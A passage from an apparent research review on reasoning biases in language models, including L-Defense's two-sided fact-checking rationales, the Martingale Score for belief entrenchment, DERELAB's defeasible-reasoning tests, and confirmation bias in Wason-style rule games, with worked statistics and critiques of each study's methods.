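On 200 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, labelled true, half true or false, L-Defense had an average F1 of 60.1 with LLaMA2 and 61.2 with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 judging the claim by itself scored 44.4, and the best earlier system scored 55.7. On a larger set from the site PolitiFact, which has six labels, L-Defense scored 31.4 with LLaMA2 and 30.5 with GPT-3.5, barely above the earlier system's 30.4. The L-Defense scores are the best of ten runs, so they somewhat overstate its typical performance.

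The LLaMA2 version's score fell from 60.1 to 51.8 when the final model read the extracted sentences instead of the rationales, so writing out the two cases helped. When GPT-3.5 replaced the trained model in the last step, the score fell to 29.7, well below the 44.4 that GPT-3.5 scored without any rationales. Its average recall was 38.9%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Reading a case for each side seems to have made GPT-3.5's judgement worse, perhaps because "half true" then looks like a safe answer.

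Later systems extend the idea. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) splits a claim into smaller ones and writes supporting and refuting explanations for each before it reaches a verdict. In *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?* (2025), Zhang, Feng and colleagues train a model on both correct and deliberately wrong reasoning about each news item. Llama 3 needs the true label to write this reasoning, so using the reasoning in a test would give away the answer. They therefore train a second model to imitate the first model from the news text alone. L-Defense avoids this problem because it writes both rationales regardless of the true label.

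L-Defense still gives its users a one-sided explanation in most cases. It shows both rationales when its verdict is "half true", but when the verdict is "true" or "false", it shows only the rationale for that label. If that label is wrong, the user doesn't see the opposing rationale, which the system has already written.

### When a second side helps

Two opposing rationales can help a reader if the one for the right label tends to be better and the reader can tell. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the soundness of GPT-3.5's rationales from 1 to 5. For false claims, rationales arguing for "false" averaged 4.21 and those arguing for "true" averaged 3.88. For true claims, rationales arguing for "true" averaged 4.45 and those arguing for "false" averaged 3.92. These gaps are small, and if they varied from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 1 point, a reader who always chose the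 sounder rationale would be right on 63% of false claims and 70% of true ones.

The rationales for "true" also tended to be more informative, even for half-true claims (4.28 versus 3.98). It is easier to write something informative about an event than about the lack of evidence for it. A model trained on claims with known labels can learn to correct for this difference, but an ordinary reader may mistake it for evidence that a claim is true. This could be one reason the trained model used the rationales so much better than GPT-3.5 did.

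Adding a rationale for the opposing side does little good when it mainly makes a bad case seem credible. One of the Snopes claims was that the US Supreme Court had ruled against Nancy Pelosi on impeachment. The claim was false, but L-Defense also required a rationale for "true". GPT-3.5's rationale was that Pelosi had called a new justice illegitimate, and that this disagreement showed the court had ruled against her. A reader who gave both rationales equal weight would move towards a 50% probability that the claim was true, even though it had no support.

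The effect of two-sided rationales also depends on how much the reader already knows. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they might be able to solve a problem with more time judged 64% of answers correctly with two-sided rationales and 47% with none. People who said they couldn't solve it judged 57% correctly with two-sided rationales and 47% with none. But people who said they already knew the answer did worse with two-sided rationales (62%) than with none (80%). The 62% may come from as few as 13 judgements, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the common-sense ratings, where people could usually recognise the right answer and seeing both sides made it stand out less.

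## Belief entrenchment in forecasts and paper reviews

When a model reasons before answering, a one-sided rationale could strengthen its initial opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief entrenchment and defines it as a systematic tendency to update beliefs in favour of existing leanings regardless of the evidence. The paper's measure needs no answer key, so it also works on questions with no agreed answer or whose outcome nobody knows yet.

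### Why belief changes should average zero

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.30 and is waiting for a report. There is a 40% chance that the report will be favourable, which would raise the forecast to 0.60. An unfavourable report must then lower it to 0.10, to keep the average at 0.30 (0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10). The forecast is more likely to fall than to rise, but the average change is zero, as the martingale property requires:

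E[later belief − prior belief | prior belief] = 0

An earlier paper, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), used the property to test how models learn from sequences of simple data, such as random numbers. He and colleagues apply it to written reasoning, using a regression across many questions:

belief change = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four questions and ends at 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, and the slope is:

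M = Σ (change − mean change)(prior − mean prior) / Σ (prior − mean prior)² = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2

Anyone who knew only the model's prior could have predicted that its high beliefs would rise and its low ones would fall.

The constant matters too. If the same model had ended 0.10 lower on every question, the slope would still be 0.2, but the beliefs that started at 0.6 and 0.8 would have fallen to 0.52 and 0.76, even though both started above 0.5. A model that raised every belief by 0.10 would have a slope of zero, even though its changes would be perfectly predictable.

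### Slopes on three kinds of question

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, which are all far behind the best models of late 2026. The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They also judged contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side.

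GPT-4o estimated each model's belief from the model's reasoning, giving one probability for the belief at the start and one after each step. Wan and colleagues had instead taken the prior from a model's answer probabilities.

With chain of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups (a setup is one model with one system prompt on one kind of question), and significantly so in 48. He et al. report average slopes of 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.086 for paper reviews. These slopes are for a single step of reasoning. If every step had the same slope, five steps would compound to a slope of about 0.20 for forecasts (1.037⁵ − 1) and about 0.63 for contested opinions.

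The models were run with no system prompt, with one that instructed them to consider that they might be wrong (critical thinking), or with one that instructed them to argue only for their existing belief (prior-conforming). The table gives the average slope over the six models, calculated from the published scores.

| Questions | Method | No system prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
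| Forecasts | Chain of thought | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Forecasts | Debate | −0.014 | −0.008 | −0.009 |
| Contested opinions | Chain of thought | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Contested opinions | Debate | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Paper reviews | Chain of thought | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |
| Paper reviews | Debate | 0.123 | 0.165 | 0.140 |

The prior-conforming prompt was partly a check on the measure, since a model that follows it should become more entrenched. On forecasts, the slope doubled as expected. But on paper reviews, the slope was negative for three of the six models, the three exceptions among the 54 setups. Perhaps a model that is not allowed to express doubt starts with an extreme position, so its belief has little room to move except back. A model can therefore argue for one side throughout and still get a score that suggests the opposite of entrenchment. The reported average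 of 0.086 for paper reviews ignores the minus signs, and is 0.057 when they are included.

DeepSeek R1, the only model of the six trained to reason at length, had an average slope of 0.051 on contested opinions, compared with 0.112 for the other five. That fits the idea that such training helps, but one model isn't enough to establish it.

### Other reasons for a positive slope

A model can also have a positive slope because its first statements were too cautious. If the events in the worked example happen 14%, 38%, 62% and 86% of the time, the model's later beliefs are exactly right. Its slope is still 0.2, even though its reasoning only corrected the excess caution.

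The way the judge worked could also produce a positive slope. It saw all the steps at once and filled in all the probabilities in a single reply, so the conclusion could have influenced its figure for the start. Suppose a perfectly rational reasoner moves from p to p + Δ, but the judge records the start as p + kΔ. The measured slope is then:

M = k(1 − k) Var(Δ) / [Var(p) + k² Var(Δ)]

If k is 0.1 and the changes vary as much as the starting beliefs, this gives a slope of about 0.09, close to the averages for opinions and reviews. If the standard deviation of the changes is half that of the starting beliefs, the slope is about 0.02. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent this.

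The prompt also asked the judge for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". The starting figure is therefore GPT-4o's opinion of the question before any reasoning, even when the model under test is Llama 4. He et al. consider judge bias highly unlikely because GPT-4o's figures correlated with those of three other models (0.75 to 0.78) and two people (0.72 and 0.88). But the people followed the same procedure as the models, so they could have made the same kind of error.

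Random error in the judge's readings has the opposite effect. If a reading of the prior happens to be too high, the change that follows looks too small, so high priors seem to fall and low ones to rise. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, derive the slope that a perfectly rational reasoner would get when the readings have independent errors with variance σ²:

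M = −σ² / [Var(b) + σ²]

Here b is the true belief. In their simulation of a rational reasoner, the measured slope was −0.035. They corrected it by using the reading from one step earlier, whose error has nothing to do with the errors in the next two:

corrected M = Cov(next change, previous reading) / Cov(current reading, previous reading)

This brought the slope to 0.002. Independent errors therefore can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. If the errors were independent, the true slopes would be larger than the measured ones. However, the correction fails if errors at neighbouring steps are correlated, which is likely when one judge fills in every step in the same reply.

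Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected score to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results. The slopes were negative at every stage, which means that the models overreacted to the results. They also overreacted by a second measure. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved that a rational reasoner's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as its uncertainty falls, but the models' beliefs moved more. For a yes/no question, movement is the squared change in belief and uncertainty is p(1 − p). The forecaster at 0.30 starts with an uncertainty of 0.21 and expects 0.15 after the report, so the expected fall is 0.06, which equals the expected movement (0.4 × 0.30² + 0.6 × 0.20²).

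This is consistent with the earlier results, because He and colleagues gave the models no new information while they reasoned. A model could entrench its belief when it reads only its own text and still overreact to new data. *BayesBench* (2026) also reports that larger models can overreact to coin flips, though *DERELAB* (2026) reports confirmation bias in most of its tests of belief revision.

### The link with forecast accuracy

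To find out whether entrenchment goes with worse forecasts, He and colleagues used the Brier score. It counts an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a write-up from Anthropic's AI safety fellowship programme, gives scores of 0.20 to 0.27 for eight models and 0.15 for a crowd of human forecasters.

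Setups with larger slopes tended to have worse Brier scores. For forecasts with chain of thought, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. The association remained when He and colleagues controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt.

The study is inconsistent about whether entrenchment is linked to lower accuracy in paper reviews. Its limitations section makes the narrower, safer claim that the study does not demonstrate this link for reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves noisy. Elsewhere, it states that the link holds across all setups, including both forecasts and reviews.

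The analysis also uses the slope's absolute value, so it counts overreaction as entrenchment. This makes no difference for forecasts with chain of thought, where all 18 slopes were positive. With debate, 12 of the 18 were negative and none differed significantly from zero, so their sizes may be mostly noise.

A correlation across setups does not establish that entrenchment causes the errors. For example, the prior-conforming prompt forbids any mention of the opposing view. This restriction could raise the slope and worsen the forecast by leaving out evidence, even if the rise in confidence did little harm by itself. He et al. nevertheless write that they demonstrated causality for forecasting.

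The direct effect of a positive slope on a model's Brier score can be small. If events happen with frequency q and a model always assigns them probability p, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The table shows this score for the worked example, where the slope is 0.2, under three assumed values of q.

| True frequencies | Brier score before reasoning | Brier score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
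| Equal to the later beliefs | 0.180 | 0.178 |
| Equal to the priors | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| 50% for every question | 0.300 | 0.322 |

Exaggerating sound first impressions worsens the Brier score by only 0.002, while the best and worst of the eight models differ by 0.07. Exaggerating worthless ones worsens it ten times as much. If entrenched setups had much worse Brier scores, poor first impressions probably account for a good part of the difference.

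A researcher could test whether the predictable part of the belief changes makes forecasts less accurate by estimating the slope and constant on one set of questions, then subtracting the predictable part of each belief change on another set. If the forecasts improved, the predictable change had been making them less accurate, whereas if they got worse, the model had been right to become more confident.

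In He and colleagues' data, reasoning also moved beliefs slightly more towards the true outcome than away from it overall, but under the prior-conforming prompt it brought them no closer.

### Prompts and debate as remedies

Asking the models to think critically had little effect. On forecasts with chain of thought, it lowered the average slope from 0.031 to 0.018, but over 90% of the reduction came from Gemini, whose slope fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The slope rose for three of the other five models. On paper reviews, the average slope hardly changed.

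Across all setups, He and colleagues report averages of 0.075 without a system prompt, 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt and 0.082 with the prior-conforming one. These averages also seem to have been calculated without minus signs. With the signs kept, the published scores average 0.070, 0.066 and 0.064, so the prior-conforming prompt, which asked for entrenchment, has the lowest average. In an appendix, they use a regression on the individual belief changes and report a much stronger effect for the prior-conforming prompt. The results for forecasts support this, but the results for paper reviews do not.

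Prompts that improve one task may not improve another. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compared a range of system prompts and found no correlation between models' accuracy on forecasts and on paper reviews. The average Brier score for forecasts ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts.

Debate brought the slope close to zero on forecasts, as expected if each speaker's turn pushes the belief towards that speaker's side. It lowered the average slope somewhat on contested opinions, but raised it on paper reviews, from 0.057 with chain of thought to 0.143. He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but their regression estimates a single effect of debate for all three kinds of question, so it does not show the increase on reviews. The comparison between debate and chain of thought is also rough, because slopes are measured per step and a turn in a debate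 may contain more reasoning than a paragraph of a chain of thought.

A slope near zero would not mean that debate makes answers more accurate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each debater's belief as a tally of answers, to which the debater adds the answers it sees from others. If the others' average belief in the correct answer equals the debater's own, its expected belief in that answer is the same after the round as before. *Debate or Vote* also calls this a martingale, but here the property is undesirable, because debate is not expected to increase belief in the correct answer.

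A good reasoner does make such progress, because evidence should on average raise belief in the correct answer, even though the reasoner does not know which answer that is. Someone who knows that the event will happen can expect the forecast of 0.30 to rise, although the forecaster can't predict the average direction of the next change. Given that the event will happen, the chance of a favourable report is 80% (0.4 × 0.60 / 0.30), so the expected later forecast is 0.50.

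*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with another theory, in which debate raises expected accuracy if at least one response in the pool fits the correct reading of the problem well. The two theories make different assumptions, so both can be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains the debaters so that their private criticism of the arguments favours the correct answer, which adds the upward drift that the neutral model lacks.

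### Training models to satisfy the property

He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective. A model trained on this score alone could easily reach a slope of zero without becoming useful, either by never changing its beliefs or by answering 0.5 to everything. The martingale property constrains how beliefs change but not whether they were accurate to begin with.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to meet a related condition. When a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times with its earlier answers in view, the probabilities it gives each option should stay the same on average, because its own answers add no new information. With Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced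 the early drift, and so did training with a penalty for drift. Accuracy did not fall, and the probabilities were better calibrated once they had settled. But Kim and colleagues measured average drift rather than the slope on the prior, so their results don't show whether training can remove entrenchment from written reasoning.

Applying Bayes' rule explicitly doesn't guarantee better forecasts either, because the result depends on how accurate the estimated likelihoods are. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and a language model revises both after each web search. When the researchers instead had the model estimate how likely each piece of evidence was and applied Bayes' rule to those estimates, the forecasts were less accurate.

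Researchers can train models on several such measures with TruthSeekingGym, an open-source tool described in *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, whose tests include the martingale property. In the accompanying experiments, reported in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, training on one measure failed to improve another, or made it worse, about half the time. None of these combinations made forecasts more accurate. Using the Brier score as the reward did improve accuracy, making forecasts better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, but it requires questions whose outcomes are already known.

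## Whether models revise a judgement when evidence weakens it

The forecasting models received no new information while they reasoned. *DERELAB* tests whether models give up a conclusion when new evidence undermines it. It uses defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds only until a further fact defeats it. Birds generally fly, so someone who hears that Tweety is a bird can conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they should drop that conclusion, even though Tweety is still a bird and birds still generally fly.

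A program generates the conversations, in which the model first reads general rules (for example, that tools are generally made of titanium) and a question about one object, and then receives new facts one at a time. After each fact, it judges whether the information so far supports the conclusion, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". In the default reasoning task, which uses chains of rules, it also labels the fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. In the inheritance task, where objects inherit properties from the categories above them, the model only judges whether the conclusion holds.

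The program works out the correct answers from the rules. The objects have invented names such as "Zibber", so nothing a model learned about them in training can support an outdated answer. The researchers ran 900 conversations with nine models, and tested one of them, Qwen3-32B, with and without extended thinking.

### Supporting and weakening facts

The researchers took a model's own previous answer as its prior, whether or not it was right. In the two main conditions the model has just answered "yes". The next fact then either supports the conclusion, and so agrees with the model's belief, or weakens it. The measure of bias is the difference in accuracy:

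bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after weakening facts

In other conditions, the model has already answered "no" and receives a fact that changes nothing, or it has answered "unknown".

The gap was significantly above zero in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, though in one of those 17 it was less than one percentage point. The researchers left out a twentieth combination, GPT-5-mini on inheritance, because the model made no errors after supporting facts. The table shows the default-reasoning results in per cent, with the gap in percentage points. The last two columns show how often a model called a fact "weakening", first for facts that did weaken the conclusion and then for negative-sounding facts that changed nothing because the conclusion had already been overturned.

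| Model | Right after supporting fact | Right after weakening fact | Bias gap | Weakening facts called "weakening" | Harmless facts called "weakening" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 93.5 | 64.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 66.8 | 95.4 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 54.8 | 85.1 | 83.9 |
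| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 22.4 | 66.5 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 8.8 | 97.0 | 20.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0 | 86.8 | 8.2 | 88.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 70.8 | 34.9 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4 | 96.1 | −0.7 | 73.2 | 25.1 |

A large gap could reflect a tendency to answer "yes" rather than a failure to revise earlier judgements. The right answer is normally "yes" after a supporting fact and "no" after a weakening one, so a model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 100 points. Cases where a model has answered "no" and a new fact restores the conclusion would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that resists revision would stay at "no" and one biased towards "yes" would switch. The conversations can contain such facts, but the analysis excludes them. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't fully explain GPT-5.1's result, though, because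 on inheritance it was right after 71.2% of weakening facts.

### Calling a fact weakening and keeping the "yes"

GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the weakening facts but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. In at least 75% of cases, then, it correctly labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion but failed to revise its answer. If that also happens in classification, a rationale that accurately reports the contrary evidence won't be enough to ensure a correct classification.

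Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B show the same pattern, but their labels are poor evidence that they understood the facts. Both labelled harmless negative facts "weakening" almost as often as facts that did weaken the judgement, so they may have been reacting to words such as "not". GPT-5-mini made that mistake only 7.1% of the time, so it could evidently tell the two kinds of fact apart.

GPT-5-mini may have interpreted the question differently from the answer key. In ordinary speech, a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, and the default-reasoning prompt doesn't define when a weakened conclusion stops being supported. On the inheritance task, where the prompt specifies when to answer "no", GPT-5-mini was right after 99.7% of weakening facts. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a clearer definition of "no" would be easy to test. When the correct answer changed between the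 start and end of a series of facts, GPT-5-mini finished on its outdated first answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

### Question order and extended thinking

The models normally said whether the conclusion held before they labelled the fact's effect on it, so they could have chosen a label to fit the answer they had just given. The researchers reversed the order for six models. The bias gap hardly changed for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five. It rose from 67.0 to 81.6 points for Qwen3-32B, for example, and from −0.7 to 25.9 for Gemma-4-MoE. Stating a fact's effect first therefore didn't help the models act on it.

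The labels became much less accurate. Gemma-4-31B recognised 97.0% of weakening facts in the original order and 26.4% in the reversed one. The researchers conclude that much of the original accuracy came from fitting the label to the earlier answer. This could be true of Gemma-4-31B, which had usually just said "no". It fits Qwen3-32B less well, because that model had usually not said "no" and its accuracy still fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Gemma-4-31B also recognised fewer supporting facts (11.2%, down from 46.4%), so the reversed format may simply have been confusing. GPT-5-mini, the most striking case, was not among the six models.

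Qwen3-32B was more accurate after supporting facts than after weakening facts, but extended thinking reduced this gap from 67.0 points to 0.8 on default reasoning and from 29.5 to 6.5 on inheritance. On default reasoning, its accuracy rose by almost 57 points after weakening facts and fell by 9.5 after supporting facts.

This result comes from one model, and GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a gap of 66.8 points. The prompts required a one-word answer with no explanation, so Qwen3-32B could work through the rules only in thinking mode. It may therefore have improved because thinking mode let it do the logic at all, as with the algebra problems. The experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary chain of thought would have worked as well.

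### Giving up a conclusion too easily

Models also make the opposite mistake of abandoning an answer that the remaining evidence still supports. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, withdrew a fact that supported an answer and checked whether the model accounted for any remaining support. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose it chooses B, who has priority, and the user then withdraws that priority. If B also has the highest score, B is still the right choice.

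Ten open models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. A short chain of thought raised the second figure to 74.5%. Some of the remaining rationales dropped option B from the comparison, as though it had been disqualified when it only lost priority. The models showed the same imbalance on two sets of logic problems, but when they answered directly on a set of story questions, they showed the reverse.

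Qwen3 models erred in both directions. Qwen3-32B usually failed to give up a defeated "yes", while Qwen3-14B kept a justified choice of candidate in only 17.1% of cases. The set-up may explain some of this difference. A user who withdraws a fact and immediately repeats the question seems to hint that the first answer was wrong, much like asking "Are you sure?". *DERELAB* repeats its question after every fact, including irrelevant ones, so the repetition doesn't hint that the previous answer was wrong.

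A remedy that only makes models more likely to revise their answers could therefore fix their failure to revise but lead them to change answers that should stay the same. Park and colleagues told five models to review the remaining evidence, which raised their accuracy on answers that should stay the same by an average of 3.2 points. Training on each task raised it by 32 to 53 points. Training only on the candidate task raised it by just 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks.

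### Looking for evidence that could refute a guess

The experimenter chose the evidence in these tests, but in *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) let the model choose it, using a game based on Wason's 1960 experiment. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without thinking mode, and ran 80 games per set-up.

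A test is confirming if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess. Suppose the game starts with 97, 67, 37 and the model guesses "all prime numbers", when the rule is "contains a prime". Any three primes will get a "yes", so the model could test primes for all 45 rounds without learning that its guess is wrong. Testing 4, 6, 7 would also get a "yes", which would refute the guess.

Jhaveri and colleagues report ratios of non-confirming to confirming tests from 0.14 to 0.72, which means that 58% to 88% of tests were confirming. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and set-ups with a smaller share of confirming tests tended to succeed more often.

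Confirming tests, which use examples that fit the model's guess, are sometimes the right ones to run. If the rule is "all prime numbers" and the model guesses "all positive numbers", it can test 4, 6, 8. These numbers fit the guess but get a "no", which refutes it. A confirming test is useless only when the guess is narrower than the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but assume that their hidden rules are generally broad, although some are as narrow as "all cube numbers".

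Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, criticise the study for not tracking how each guess relates to the rule. Their own game uses words, with examples chosen to suggest too narrow a rule, such as three vertebrates when the rule is "animals". Across 12 models, those that ran a larger share of confirming tests tended to succeed less (correlation −0.78). The link also held in an analysis of single games that allowed for differences between models, so it isn't only because better models test differently.

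The two studies had different results for reasoning models. In the word game, confirming tests made up 66% to 82% of all tests for instruction-tuned models and 24% to 39% for the stronger reasoning models. In the number game, turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's share of confirming tests from 67% to 88%, even as its success rate rose from 33% to 41%. This is the same model whose bias gap almost disappeared with extended thinking. Thinking may help a model draw the right conclusion from the evidence it has without making it look for better evidence.

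### Prompts and training that encourage refutation

Jhaveri and colleagues tested two remedies that psychologists developed for people. In the "think in opposites" prompt, they told the model to pick a feature of the example, reverse it and see whether the numbers still fit. In the "dual goal" prompt, they asked it for two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't.

The study's main gain, from 42% to 56% of rules found, matches the average for models in thinking mode, which found about 55% with opposites and 57% with the dual goal. Models without thinking found 19% at baseline, 25% with opposites and 13% with the dual goal.

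Changing how a model tests rules doesn't always make it more successful. In an easier version of the task, Qwen3-32B was given a list of possible rules and told that they were equally likely. The opposites prompt raised its ratio of non-confirming to confirming tests from 1.0 to 2.0, but its success rate rose only from 77% to 79%.

The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed under the opposites prompt, so that they would test this way without the prompt. The researchers checked whether this carried over to two other kinds of task. In the Blicket test, the model works out which objects switch on a machine, and by what rule. In the mathematics tests, it gets up to five more attempts after learning that its answer was wrong. The table shows the percentage solved before and after training, with an asterisk marking statistically significant changes.

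| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Number rules | 21 → 35 | 41 → 64* |
| Blicket test | 32 → 34 | 57 → 77* |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 33 → 60* | 73 → 80 |
| Beyond AIME (mathematics) | 30 → 40* | 52 → 54 |

The training carried over to some extent, but to a different task for each model. The larger model had less room to improve on AIME 2025, though that doesn't explain its small gain on Beyond AIME. The mathematics gains also depended on telling the model that it was wrong, and a model labelling comments doesn't normally get that feedback.

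### Seeking evidence and citing it

Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the bias they measure to how models select evidence rather than how they interpret it. A model labelling a fixed comment has no new evidence to look for, so its rationale can be selective only in what it cites from the comment. In the number game, a player who makes a bad guess may eventually be told "no", but a model can finish a one-sided rationale without anything contradicting it.

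The findings apply more directly when a classifier can look things up. Before labelling "you are awful at this", a moderation model might search the earlier conversation. Searching for previous insults would be a fair test of the label "toxic", since finding none would count against it. If the model instead searched a long gaming chat for any rude word, it would probably find one whichever label was right, so the search wouldn't be a fair test.

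None of these studies tested whether thinking in opposites improves labels. A version of this technique for toxicity could ask the model to change one feature of a comment, such as its target, and decide whether the label still holds. But the model would make that decision using the same concept of toxicity that may have caused the original error.
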